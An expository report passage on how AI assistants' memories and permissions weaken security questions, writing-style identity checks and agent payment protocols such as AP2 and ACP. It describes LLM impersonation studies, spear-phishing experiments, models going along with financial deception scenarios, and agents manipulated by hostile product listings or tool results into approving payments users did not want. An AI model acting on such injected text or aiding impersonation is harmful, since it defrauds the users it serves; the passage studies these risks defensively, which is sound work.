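In the best-known real case, an intruder used password recovery to take over Sarah Palin's Yahoo email account in 2008, when she was the Republican candidate for vice president of the United States. According to the slides by Bonneau and colleagues, Yahoo asked first for her date of birth and then where she had met her spouse. These questions protect an account only if an impostor knows little about its owner, but a candidate's life story is public. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, criticised the mechanism at the time but had some sympathy with the designers of free email services, whose users lose passwords constantly, won't take precautions beforehand and won't accept a permanent lockout.

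Most people have had some protection because nobody has written their biography. An assistant that has talked with someone for a year holds a partial one. This puts the architect in a position similar to Palin's, except that Palin's biography was in the newspapers, while the architect's attacker has to break into an account or trick a model to get it.

Answers can also leak from the services that store them. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (2015) examined 3.9 million answers stored as plain text in a dating website's leaked database, and confirmed earlier findings based on non-public data. Users of the site could change their passwords after the leak, but not their mothers' maiden names. Attackers could therefore look up some answers well before assistants had memory, if someone had entered them on a site that leaked them.

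### What the American guidelines say

The US guidelines on digital identity deal with personal questions in two of their volumes, both from July 2025. Temoshok and colleagues cover login and recovery in SP 800-63B-4, and Temoshok and colleagues cover identity proofing in SP 800-63A-4. Taken together, the rules are:

| Situation | Rule on personal questions |
|---|---|
| Choosing a password | The service must not prompt users to use them |
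| Logging in | They are not on the list of permitted authenticators |
| Recovering an account | They are not among the four recognised methods |
| Verifying identity at enrolment | The service must not use them |
| Looking for signs of fraud | The service may use them |

The first rule applies only when a user picks a password, and its example of what to avoid is "What was the name of your first pet?" The list in the second row keeps such questions out of login. A service must use something on that list, which includes passwords, one-time codes and cryptographic keys, but not a pet's name.

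The rules for account recovery are a little less clear. The four recognised methods are recovery codes the user saved earlier, codes the service sends to a registered address, codes it sends to a trusted friend, and a repeat of the identity proofing. The guidelines also allow an "application-specific method", such as talking to a member of staff, if the service has analysed the risk and documented its choice. However, the detailed requirements for each level of account list only codes, authenticators, repeated proofing and, in one case, a biometric match. These requirements imply that a conversation with staff can add to those methods but cannot replace them. Without them, the allowance for application-specific methods could let a help desk go back to asking personal questions, such as the name of a pet.

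The plainest of the five bans applies at enrolment, where knowledge-based verification "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification". Knowing a Social Security number doesn't count as evidence of identity either. A service may still ask for a name, address and date of birth to work out which person the applicant claims to be. This is identification in the sense used earlier, and the guidelines exclude it from their definition of knowledge-based verification. The two can sound identical to a customer on the phone, but the service treats a right answer as proof of identity only in knowledge-based verification.

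Allowing the questions in fraud checks also makes some sense, because a wrong answer can be a warning sign even when a right one proves little. A caller who doesn't know her city of birth, for example, warrants further scrutiny. This use becomes a problem if staff gradually start to treat correct answers as proof of identity.

These rules set minimum requirements for US federal information systems, apart from national security systems. Private organisations may adopt them voluntarily, but they do not bind American banks, phone companies or foreign governments. According to NIST (2025), the revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments, so NIST's view of personal questions carries some weight as expert opinion. But requirements for federal agencies don't show what companies actually do, which is what the second premise of the argument is about.

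### Who still asks

Surveys by Li's and Wang's teams found that most large websites don't accept personal facts as proof of identity. Neither team phoned call centres, so the surveys don't measure how often staff at banks or phone companies still accept a date of birth and an old address.

Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, write that today's systems still rely mainly on passwords, PINs and security questions, and that password resets still demand precise answers. They give no figures, and the first claim could be true because of passwords alone, so the paper is better evidence that security questions are still used than of how common they are. A proper survey would have researchers call companies where they are customers, report a lost phone, and record what staff ask. Until someone publishes such figures for phone lines, the part of the argument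 that relies on personal facts will lack the evidence it needs about how often companies ask for them.

The evidence does not show how often companies accept personal facts as proof of identity. But if even one company that matters to a customer accepts them, anyone who has those facts could get into the customer's account there.

### When the assistant has the answers

Google's guessing rates describe an attacker who knows how people in general answer. Someone who has read an assistant's memory may know how this person would answer. Let $s$ be what he has read, and rank the possible answers again by how likely each is in the light of it. His chance with $n$ guesses becomes

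$$\lambda_n(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(\text{answer } i \mid s)$$

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could help attackers guess passwords and answers to security questions by collecting information about a victim and estimating which secrets a person like that would choose. The paper does not demonstrate this attack. An attacker with access to an assistant's memory would not need to collect the information, and for many static security questions would have little to estimate, because the memory would already contain the answers.

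Bursztein and Caron's pair of questions shows how much difference this could make, assuming that an impostor who has read a true answer passes as often as the customer does, that he has ten guesses at any answer he hasn't read, and that the two questions are otherwise independent.

| What the memory contains | Chance of passing both questions |
|---|---|
| Neither answer | 6.9% × 14.6% ≈ 1% |
| Father's middle name only | 6.9% × 74% ≈ 5% |
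| City of birth only | 79% × 14.6% ≈ 12% |
| Both answers | 79% × 74% ≈ 59% |

In the last row, the impostor does exactly as well as the customer, so the likelihood ratio falls from 59 to 1. The first assumption may even make the service look more secure than it is, because customers fail partly by forgetting, and a thief with the text in front of him doesn't forget. But the text may be wrong. Using a judge model, Dash and colleagues found weak or no support for 9% of ChatGPT's saved memories.

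How often a memory contains such answers is unknown, as the studies of ChatGPT's memories did not count birthplaces or fathers' names. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one user in ten has told an assistant both facts and the rest have told it neither. The average chance of passing is then

$$0.1 \times 59\% + 0.9 \times 1\% \approx 7\%$$

That is seven times the stranger's rate, and nearly all of the increase falls on one tenth of the users. A company that counts losses across all its customers would probably find the average tolerable, but it would understate the risk to someone who had spent an evening with the assistant drafting a speech for her father's seventieth birthday.

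False answers to security questions made guessing easier in Google's data, because strangers could predict them. They can help against someone who has read the assistant's memory of a customer, because that memory contains her dog's real name while the service has "Tuesday" on file. This protection fails if the false answer is a common one or if she has mentioned it to the assistant. A long random answer kept in a password manager avoids both problems, but it is a second password rather than a personal fact.

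An assistant can also hold answers to all three kinds of question. A user who asks for help with a mortgage form may paste in every address from the last five years, which would answer questions drawn from records. Answers about recent activity may come more from the connected inbox than from the memory itself. Gemini can already find a hotel reservation there, and a card receipt is no harder to find. While an attacker has access, questions about last week's purchases lose much of their security advantage over questions about pets and streets.

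A thief usually loses access at some point, and questions about later events then become safer than questions about fixed facts. If someone copies the memory of the architect's assistant in March and she locks him out the same day, he will always know the name of her first pet but won't know what she bought in June. If a service has to ask personal questions after such a theft, it would do better to ask about what has happened since.

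### Questions that a model writes

Chan and Chan want to revive personal questions with the help of language models. Their complaint about the old ones is that a computer compares the text letter by letter, which punishes people who remember the fact but phrase it differently. In their design, the service keeps a profile of the customer, which can include recent account activity. A login then goes like this:

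1. The software divides the profile into segments, and a model writes the same number of questions and reference answers for each.
2. The customer replies in her own words.
3. The model judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer.
4. The software turns both texts into embeddings and measures how close they are, as a second opinion on the model's judgment.
5. The customer gets in if she passes enough of the questions.

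The researchers tested the system with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, on 1,000 questions and answers they had prepared. They made valid variants of the answers by adding or removing words without changing the meaning, and they also wrote wrong answers. The system accepted 99.5% of the valid variants and 0.1% of the wrong answers. A service can adjust how close the embeddings must be, and a stricter setting accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more valid ones.

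Chan and Chan's 0.1% is the chance that the system accepts a wrong answer, while Google's 19.7% is the chance that a stranger's answer is right, so the two figures aren't comparable. A stranger who correctly guesses "pizza" would count as a success for the attacker in Google's study but not as a false acceptance in Chan and Chan's. The 99.5% is just as limited, because it covers only answers that are already correct. It doesn't measure how many customers would remember the answer to a sample question such as which underground station they last left.

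The tests did not include an attacker who has the customer's profile. Chan and Chan came closest when they examined which parts of a document the questions come from. They had ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each write 20 questions about each of three documents, and found that both models favoured the beginning and the end. They worried that an adversary could then more easily collect the relevant facts elsewhere, so they proposed dividing the profile into segments. This helps against an attacker who knows part of the profile, but not against one who knows all of it.

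Suppose a service asks three questions and requires three right answers. Using the published rates, and treating the questions as independent, an impostor who answers wrongly every time gets in about once in a billion attempts ($0.001^3$). Now assume that a stolen memory supplies the right answer to four questions in five. He gets in about half the time:

$$(0.8 \times 0.995)^3 \approx 0.50$$

Asking more questions lowers an impostor's chance of passing, to about 10% for ten questions. But a real customer with a 90% chance of remembering each answer would get all ten right only about a third of the time. The service would therefore have to allow some mistakes, which would also help the impostor.

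The figure of four in five is an assumed overlap between the information the service holds about a customer and the information her assistant holds, and whether the scheme works depends on it. A bank could keep the overlap low by asking about transactions that leave no email and that nobody would mention in a chat, but customers tend to forget those too. The tolerant marking may increase the overlap, because an assistant's notes are often third-person paraphrases, and a system that required exact wording would reject some answers that this one accepts.

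The design has an advantage over fixed questions because the service can keep writing new ones as the customer's life goes on. That would help the architect only after she has locked the thief out of her notes. The profile that the service keeps to write these questions could also be stolen.

A full public demonstration of the danger would show someone taking facts from an assistant's memory and a real service accepting them as proof of identity. Paul's test on Claude, which exposed his own security-question answers, shows the first part. The Palin case shows the second, though the facts did not come from an assistant. Google's data predate assistants with memory, and Chan and Chan did not test stolen facts, so neither study shows both parts together. The connection is therefore an inference, but a small one, because a clerk who hears the right pet's name cannot tell where the caller learned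 it.

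## Writing style as proof of identity

The architect's accountant decides whether an email is really from her by whether it sounds like her, without asking any security questions. He probably couldn't say which features of her writing he relies on. Researchers have found ways to make the same judgment by measurement, and since 2025 several teams have used software and friends of the person imitated to test how well language models can copy an individual's writing.

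### How software compares two texts

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) distinguishes two stylometric tasks. In authorship attribution, an analyst picks the writer of a text from a small pool of candidates. In authorship verification, which is the task the accountant faces, the analyst decides whether one named person wrote the text.

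In the classic 1963 example of authorship attribution, Mosteller and Wallace counted 70 function words (small grammatical words such as "by" and "to") to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. People use these words whatever their subject and seldom think about them, so a person's use of them is hard to fake. Early researchers also measured sentence length and syntax, according to *Sui Generis* (2024). Other methods count punctuation marks or short runs of letters. Many newer systems turn each text into an embedding (a list of numbers), as a search of an assistant's memory does, but they are trained to give similar embeddings to texts by the same writer.

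The software then measures how far apart two lists are. For embeddings $a$ and $b$, a common choice is the cosine distance:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used a network called LUAR to measure the distance between Amazon reviews of about 700 words. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. The researchers set a threshold of 0.265 and treated any closer pair as the work of one author. Because the two groups overlap, any threshold rejects some genuine texts and accepts some from strangers, and moving it to reduce one error increases the other.

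Forensic linguists often report the strength of the evidence instead of a yes or no. If $s$ is the score for a pair of texts, they calculate

$$\text{LLR} = \log \frac{p(s \mid \text{same author})}{p(s \mid \text{different authors})}$$

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the discussion of security questions. A positive value is evidence for the same author, a negative value is evidence for different authors, and a value near zero is uninformative.

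An error rate of 10%, which is typical of the better systems, produces many false alarms in daily use. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails that appear to come from people it knows, and one is forged. Software that misses 10% of forgeries and wrongly flags 10% of genuine emails will probably catch the forgery, but it will also flag about 100 genuine emails, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. The same error rate is much less of a problem for a linguist comparing one disputed letter with a suspect's known writing.

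### What an impersonator needs besides style

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie on a round-the-world cruise, then emailed her family and friends for almost three years, posing as her. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recount that he had noticed how often she used semicolons and copied the habit. Linguists on the case could tell the two writers apart because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

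The semicolons were surface style. He presumably also knew private facts about her, since a husband knows who his wife's friends are and what they talk about. The circumstances helped too, because nobody expects a woman on a world cruise to visit in person. An impersonator needs some mixture of style, shared facts, and the right moment and channel, and more of one can make up for less of another.

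A long history with an assistant contains many facts about the user. It also shows when things will happen, because people ask for help with what they are about to do. Someone who read the architect's chats would know which week her tax return was due. Whether the assistant also gives an impersonator a channel depends on whether it can send messages from her own account, which is determined by its permissions rather than its memory.

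The history is least reliable as a guide to a person's writing style, and how well it works depends heavily on how the product stores it. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) describes a small test in which 15 people compared a model's reply to a Twitter conversation with the reply the real person had written. When the model was given the original wording, 33% preferred its reply as more authentic, 47% preferred the real one and 20% chose both. When it was given only a paraphrase, nobody preferred its reply and 93% preferred the real one. The sample is too small to give precise percentages, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance. An intruder who wanted to imitate someone's style would therefore probably need the transcripts rather than the saved notes.

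Even transcripts mostly record how someone talks to a machine, so the architect's prompts about drainage regulations won't show how she signs off messages to her sister. *PromptPrint* (2026) examined whether users' prompts identify them. The scores for a user's own prompts and for other people's differed by 0.95 standard deviations on average, so styles differ between people. But software using style alone matched a prompt to the right user only 24.9% of the time, because the same person writes short commands when asking for code and writes quite differently when asking about a fact.

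Connected accounts can give an assistant access to messages the user has written to other people. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Critics objected mainly on behalf of the people the user messages, who are not notified and cannot opt out. Such an archive is far more useful to an impersonator than the user's chats with the assistant, because it shows how the user writes to each friend.

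Assistants may also be making writing style weaker evidence of identity. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to sound like themselves, but the results stayed closer to the AI's style than to their own unaided writing. Participants in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) who relied heavily on a model said their essays were less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. If the accountant has known the architect for years through emails that her assistant drafted, the style the accountant recognizes is partly the assistant's, and an impostor who uses the same product can imitate it more easily. Neither study tested whether using the same assistant helps an impostor.

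### Imitations that software judged

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of how well models imitate ordinary people's writing. It used emails, news articles, Reddit posts and blogs by 400 people. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what a new text should say. Verification software then compared each imitation with the text the person had written on that subject. Four of the models also did the task with only the summary.

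| Genre | Accepted as the same author, no samples | Accepted, five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The ranges cover the four models that did both. The email results are less alarming than they look, because a model that had seen none of a person's writing still passed as that person 85% of the time (middle column). The software must therefore have been responding largely to content, which the summary had supplied. Adding writing samples raised the pass rate by about 11 percentage points for emails and roughly 7 to 11 for blogs, and going from two samples to ten made little difference. A commercial detector of AI text flagged most of the imitations as machine-made, although it missed 54% of Gemini's emails.

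Zeng and Nini found nearly the opposite, partly using emails from the same source, the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. They gave GPT-4o writing samples from people in three collections (76 email writers, 46 senders of text messages and 60 Twitter users) and had it rewrite a text by somebody else in each person's style. Six established verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, though their results were least certain for emails. Elaborate instructions worked no better than a single sentence.

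The difference in set-up probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang, Tripto and colleagues trained their own verifiers and compared texts on the same subject. Zeng and Nini started from a stranger's text, and for three of their six methods they replaced topic words with grammatical labels. Their design comes closer to measuring style alone. But an impostor has no reason to leave the topic out, and the accountant will read the message with its topic words intact.

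Some methods even rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for the imitations. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to GPT-4o's more varied vocabulary, since people repeat favorite phrases more than the model did. Because no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have correctly rejected at most 59% ($1/1.69$) of the genuine emails by other people. It was therefore not very good at telling office workers apart, although it had separated Amazon reviewers well.

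GPT-4o dates from 2024. Gupta and Ishihara tested models available in January 2026, each with three reviews by one of 100 Amazon reviewers. They had picked the 100 whose style varied least, which makes the test generous to the models, since consistent writers turned out to be easier to imitate. (Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.) The share of imitations under the 0.265 threshold was:

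| Model | Accepted as the same author |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini got its lead mostly by copying. Its reviews repeated about 700 sentences from the samples word for word under each of two sets of instructions, one of which forbade copying. Two sets of genuine reviews by the same people shared only 58 sentences. Copying is a failure in a test of whether a model has learned a style, but it could still help a fraudster, because a recipient may be reassured by a sentence they have received before.

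These tests cover low-effort imitation. Gupta and Ishihara also cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose more strategic attacks with open models got impersonations past verification software in up to 78% of cases. Gupta and Ishihara warn that impersonations the software catches may still fool people, who seldom look as closely.

### Imitations that friends judged

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people generally do no better than chance at telling AI content from human content, and that text is harder for them than images or voices. Knowing the supposed writer ought to help them.

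In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could imitate one volunteer, using about 73,000 private messages from ten years. Judges ranked answers from several configurations of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, alongside the volunteer's own. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answers first more often than those from any configuration. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile, preferred one configuration's answers to the volunteer's. A help desk or a new client is in the same position as the strangers.

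Wellyanto and colleagues made the task more like a real chat. They built an impersonator of their lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality test, a short autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved. Each judge chatted with two players for up to ten minutes and then decided which one was him. In ten rounds the AI was paired with a friend who was also pretending to be him, and judges picked the AI seven times. In another twenty rounds it was paired with the real lead author, and judges picked the AI seven times.

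Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss. The real author won 13 of 20 rounds, but would have needed 15 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In an earlier trial without AI, people tried to distinguish a friend from another friend impersonating that person. They were right in 17 of 30 rounds, also close to chance, and even those who were wrong reported an average confidence of 72%. The rules barred personal questions unrelated to the set topic, so judges could not use the test that most people would try first.

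The AI mostly erred by overdoing things. Friends noticed that it used too many emojis and repeated the same greeting three times. One became suspicious when it didn't push back at an insult, as the author would have. Another identified the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI had the same chance to mention it in the chat but didn't.

### Does memory make the imitation better?

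Most of the experiments above supplied writing samples, but a memory may not work like a larger set of samples. Two of the teams tested memory directly by running the same model with and without it.

The larger test, *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), had 12 people to imitate and 114 judges who knew them. After a three-minute chat, a judge said whether the other party was the person or an AI. Judges also rated how human each partner seemed, from 1 to 7, on topics that called for personal knowledge and topics that didn't. The strongest imitators were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the person's own messages. Some versions could also consult a memory, using either a plain search or a layered system of summaries.

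| Partner | Passed as the person | Rating, personal topics | Rating, general topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a chat sample and layered memory | 25.0% | 3.06 | 2.79 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, no memory | 42.1% | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, plain search | 40.8% | 3.94 | 2.97 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, layered memory | 44.4% | 4.17 | 3.19 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 5.05 | 4.39 |

Layered memory raised the pass rate by 2.3 points, but the standard error was nearly 7, so the effect was not detectable. The rating rose by 0.67 on personal topics, about 1.7 standard errors, so memory may well have helped there. The rating fell slightly on general topics, where style matters most. Shi and colleagues observed that models sometimes inserted remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

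Guo and colleagues found a clearer benefit. When friends ranked answers from a fine-tuned model with and without access to the old messages, they ranked the version with access higher 61% of the time. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, and retrieving old messages helped most with questions about opinions and preferences. The 61% is statistically solid as a count of rankings, but it comes from only seven friends judging imitations of one person. As the team gave the model more years of messages, its answers grew more like the volunteer's up to about eight years and then levelled off, though the team measured this with text-matching formulas rather than friends' rankings.

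Two small experiments provide direct evidence that memory improves an imitation's content, but there is no direct evidence that it improves the style. Memory might even make the style less convincing. When Wang, Tripto and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the new text, much as a memory search would, acceptance of the emails fell from 95% to 81%. Such a narrow set of samples may show the model less of a person's stylistic range.

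Neither experiment used the memory of ChatGPT or any other commercial assistant. Those products do not retrain the model on the user, so the closest comparison in the table is the prompted models. These did worst, with Claude passing a quarter of the time and GPT-4o only 5%. All of them are at least two years old. However, someone who copies the transcripts could use them with any model.

One of the best defences in Shi's experiment is also weaker now. Judges reliably exposed the AI by asking about current events or where the person was at that moment, because the models had no access to that information. An assistant with web search and a connected calendar can often answer such questions. All the models in the experiment also eventually went along with financial deception scenarios, such as inventing an emergency to ask for money, so their safety training did not reliably prevent that use.

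### Phishing that fits the recipient

Most fraudulent messages only have to get one click, often from someone who isn't on guard, and don't have to hold up under ten minutes of questioning. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, with details chosen to suit them.

By 2024, AI had matched human experts at spear phishing, which had been skilled manual work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment that sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted who clicked the link. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could adjust. The comparison with the control emails doesn't isolate the effect of personal detail, because the emails could also have differed in quality.

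Studies from 2026 separate the two better, but they measured opinions rather than clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages at four levels of personalisation. The most personal messages were rated 7.6 points more convincing than the least personal on a scale of 0 to 100, though the second level was not reliably better than the first. The odds that people said they would open the link rose by about 28% per level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used 35 AI-written emails based on public social media posts, the more personalised emails tended to arouse less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49).

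These studies tested messages tailored to the recipient. An assistant's stolen memory of the architect would also help someone write to her accountant as her, but the studies didn't test that. They also didn't use an assistant's memory, which holds fresher and more private details than a public profile, so the effect of personalization could be larger with that material. Still, the most personal messages scored just 7.6 points higher than the least personal on a 100-point scale, and the average message already scored 60, so much of what makes these emails convincing doesn't depend on knowing the victim well.

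## Authority to act and to pay

An impostor who controls the architect's assistant may not need to impersonate her to the accountant, because the assistant is already logged in. It can send the request from her real account or pay a bill with her card, and a service that checks the login will find it valid. This risk comes from what the assistant is allowed to do, regardless of what it knows. Its extent depends on the kind of permission the user gave and on whether the people and services the assistant deals with can tell it from her.

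### How an assistant gets permission

Most assistants connect to other services through the OAuth protocol. When the architect connects her email, her browser opens the email provider's own page, where she logs in and sees which permissions the assistant is requesting. If she agrees, the provider issues an access token, a long string that the assistant's software attaches to each later request. The assistant never receives her password. The token covers only the permissions she approved, called scopes. Gmail, for example, has separate scopes for reading and sending mail. Access tokens often expire within hours, but a second, longer-lived token lets the software obtain new ones without her approving again.

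Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which means the service accepts them from anyone who presents them. A strong login on the email account doesn't prevent misuse of a token, because the provider issues the token after the login. To end the access reliably, the user has to revoke the connection in their account settings.

Each token belongs to a registered application, so the email provider can distinguish the assistant from its user, but it can't tell whether a particular request began with her or with instructions in a stranger's text. The accountant receives a message from her real address and probably has no sign that software sent it.

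Other assistants operate websites through a browser. If the user is logged in to a site, the browser sends her session cookie with the assistant's requests, just as it does with her own. A session has no scopes, so the assistant can do anything she could do there until the site asks for a fresh login. Some agents sign their web requests with a key that sites can check, but an agent in the user's own browser may look to the site just like the user. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' accounts while passing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user has the same permissions as the user.

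Stored payment details let someone with either kind of access spend money. If a shop has the architect's card on file, anyone who operates her session can probably buy something there. Her bank sees a payment to a shop she has used before. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, so the bank generally learns nothing about the assistant.

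Spending limits reduce the damage without identifying who is spending. Suppose a permission allows at most $m$ dollars per payment, $n$ payments and a total budget of $B$. The most that a misled assistant can spend under it is

$$L_{\max} = \min(nm,\, B)$$

If an assistant can make at most 12 payments of up to $150 each, within a total budget of $1,000, the most that can be lost is $1,000. With only the $150 cap, the possible loss has no limit because the assistant can pay repeatedly. A limit that the card issuer enforces holds whatever the model does, whereas a stranger's text may override one that is only written in the assistant's instructions.

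### The main payment schemes

Several companies have designed schemes that give the seller and the bank more information than an ordinary card payment does. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. Work on the standard has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

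AP2 is built on mandates, which are signed digital documents that record what an agent may do. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two types. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Each type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, and a closed one covers a single finished order. If the user is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she will be away, she approves open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs closed mandates that must meet the conditions she approved.

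OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which puts limits on a purchase into a payment token that stands in for the card details. The limits cover the amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. Under ACP's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the payment details and limits to the merchant's payment processor. The processor returns a single-use token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant to complete the order. OpenAI is not the seller, and the merchant can accept or decline orders from each agent. The merchant therefore knows that an assistant is buying, but it relies on OpenAI's assurance that the buyer agreed.

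ACP debuted with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Eco, which publishes guides to payment technology, reports that OpenAI retired that feature in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it. The protocol continued, and a new stable version came out in April.

Visa and Mastercard began by identifying agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a registered key so that the shop can distinguish an approved agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives each one substitute card numbers tied to that agent and to the user's permissions. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user authorised, which it developed with Google.

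These schemes were still changing in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports a new version of Visa CLI, the company's wallet for agents, that November. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework that would let every party to a card payment find out what the consumer authorised. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are also trying to make their schemes work together. A single standard seems unlikely to win, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), so a merchant may receive clear evidence of the buyer's wishes with one order and none with the next.

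### One pair of shoes

In a worked example in the AP2 documentation, an agent buys a limited-edition gold running shoe in women's size 9. The buyer wants one pair from one shop for at most $200 and doesn't plan to be present for the purchase.

Her assistant first drafts the two open mandates. It passes them to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, an ordinary screen that no language model controls. The screen shows her the conditions and asks her to confirm with, for example, a fingerprint. The software then creates the signed mandates, and she can leave. Six kinds of document result:

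| Document | What it fixes | Signer | Main checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | One pair of this shoe, from this shop | The assistant's provider | The shop |
| Open payment mandate | $0 to $200, to this shop | The assistant's provider | The payment companies |
| Checkout | $199, 30-day returns | The shop | The shop, against its latest version |
| Closed payment mandate | $199, from the card ending 4242 | The agent, with its own key | The payment companies |
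| Closed checkout mandate | Acceptance of this exact checkout | The agent, with its own key | The shop |
| Receipts | Whether the order and payment succeeded | The shop and its payment processor | Whoever settles a dispute |

In the example, the open mandates expire after an hour, and the agent signs both closed ones within 20 seconds. The open mandates specify the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key.

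A hash ties the order to the payment. It is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. Let $J$ be the checkout that the shop signed and $H$ the hash function. The closed checkout mandate contains a value $h_C$ and the closed payment mandate a value $h_P$, and the order is consistent only if

$$h_C = h_P = H(J)$$

If someone steals the payment mandate and attaches it to an order for a television, the check fails because the new checkout has a different hash. The companion shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, also requires the checkout mandate to include the shop's signature, which the platform's signature then covers.

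All this is good evidence about what the documents contained, but weaker evidence about the buyer. In this example, the key on the open mandates belongs to the company that provides the assistant, so the signature proves only that the company vouches for her consent. AP2 also allows a separate issuer to give the user a digital credential, which is used to sign her approval. Using the provider's key is simpler to set up, but every shop and payment company then has to decide which providers it trusts.

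A signature also can't prove that the conditions matched her wishes. If she told the assistant $120 but approved a screen that showed $200, the mandate is still valid. The signature can't prove that she was the person at the screen either, unless the confirmation step required something an intruder in her account wouldn't have.

### What security researchers found

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), the main analysis of AP2's current version, v0.2, catalogues 48 threats and rates eight as high in at least one type of deployment. Its central finding is that AP2 protects a transaction after signing but doesn't protect the product listings, tool results and messages that shape it beforehand. A manipulated agent can therefore produce a mandate that passes every check and still records something the user didn't want.

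In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50 but ended up approving a limit of $80 with no restriction on who received the money. Two safeguards had failed. The check that compared the mandate with her request consisted of instructions to a language model, which had become too permissive, and the approval screen presented the extra $30 as harmless headroom. The researchers' fix puts the rule in ordinary code outside the model and makes the screen show the exact maximum and point out a missing restriction on the payee.

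Another demonstration concerned the risk information sent with a payment, which helps payment companies decide whether to require an extra check from the cardholder. In Google's reference software, the shopping agent could alter this information, and nobody verified where it came from. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting it only if it is signed and comes from an authorised source.

The researchers had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their demonstrations show that the design permits these failures if a company builds it in certain ways, but not how often companies will do so or whether a bank's other fraud controls would catch the result.

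Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, used mathematical proof instead. They described AP2, ACP and two other protocols in the language of Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of permitted steps that break a rule. Many of the rules had this form:

$$\text{Effect}(\gamma)\text{ at time } i \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Requirement}(\gamma)\text{ at some time } j < i$$

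Here $\gamma$ is a particular transaction. For example, a shop may deliver an order only after somebody has paid for that same order. Tamarin either proves that the rule always holds in the model or produces a counterexample.

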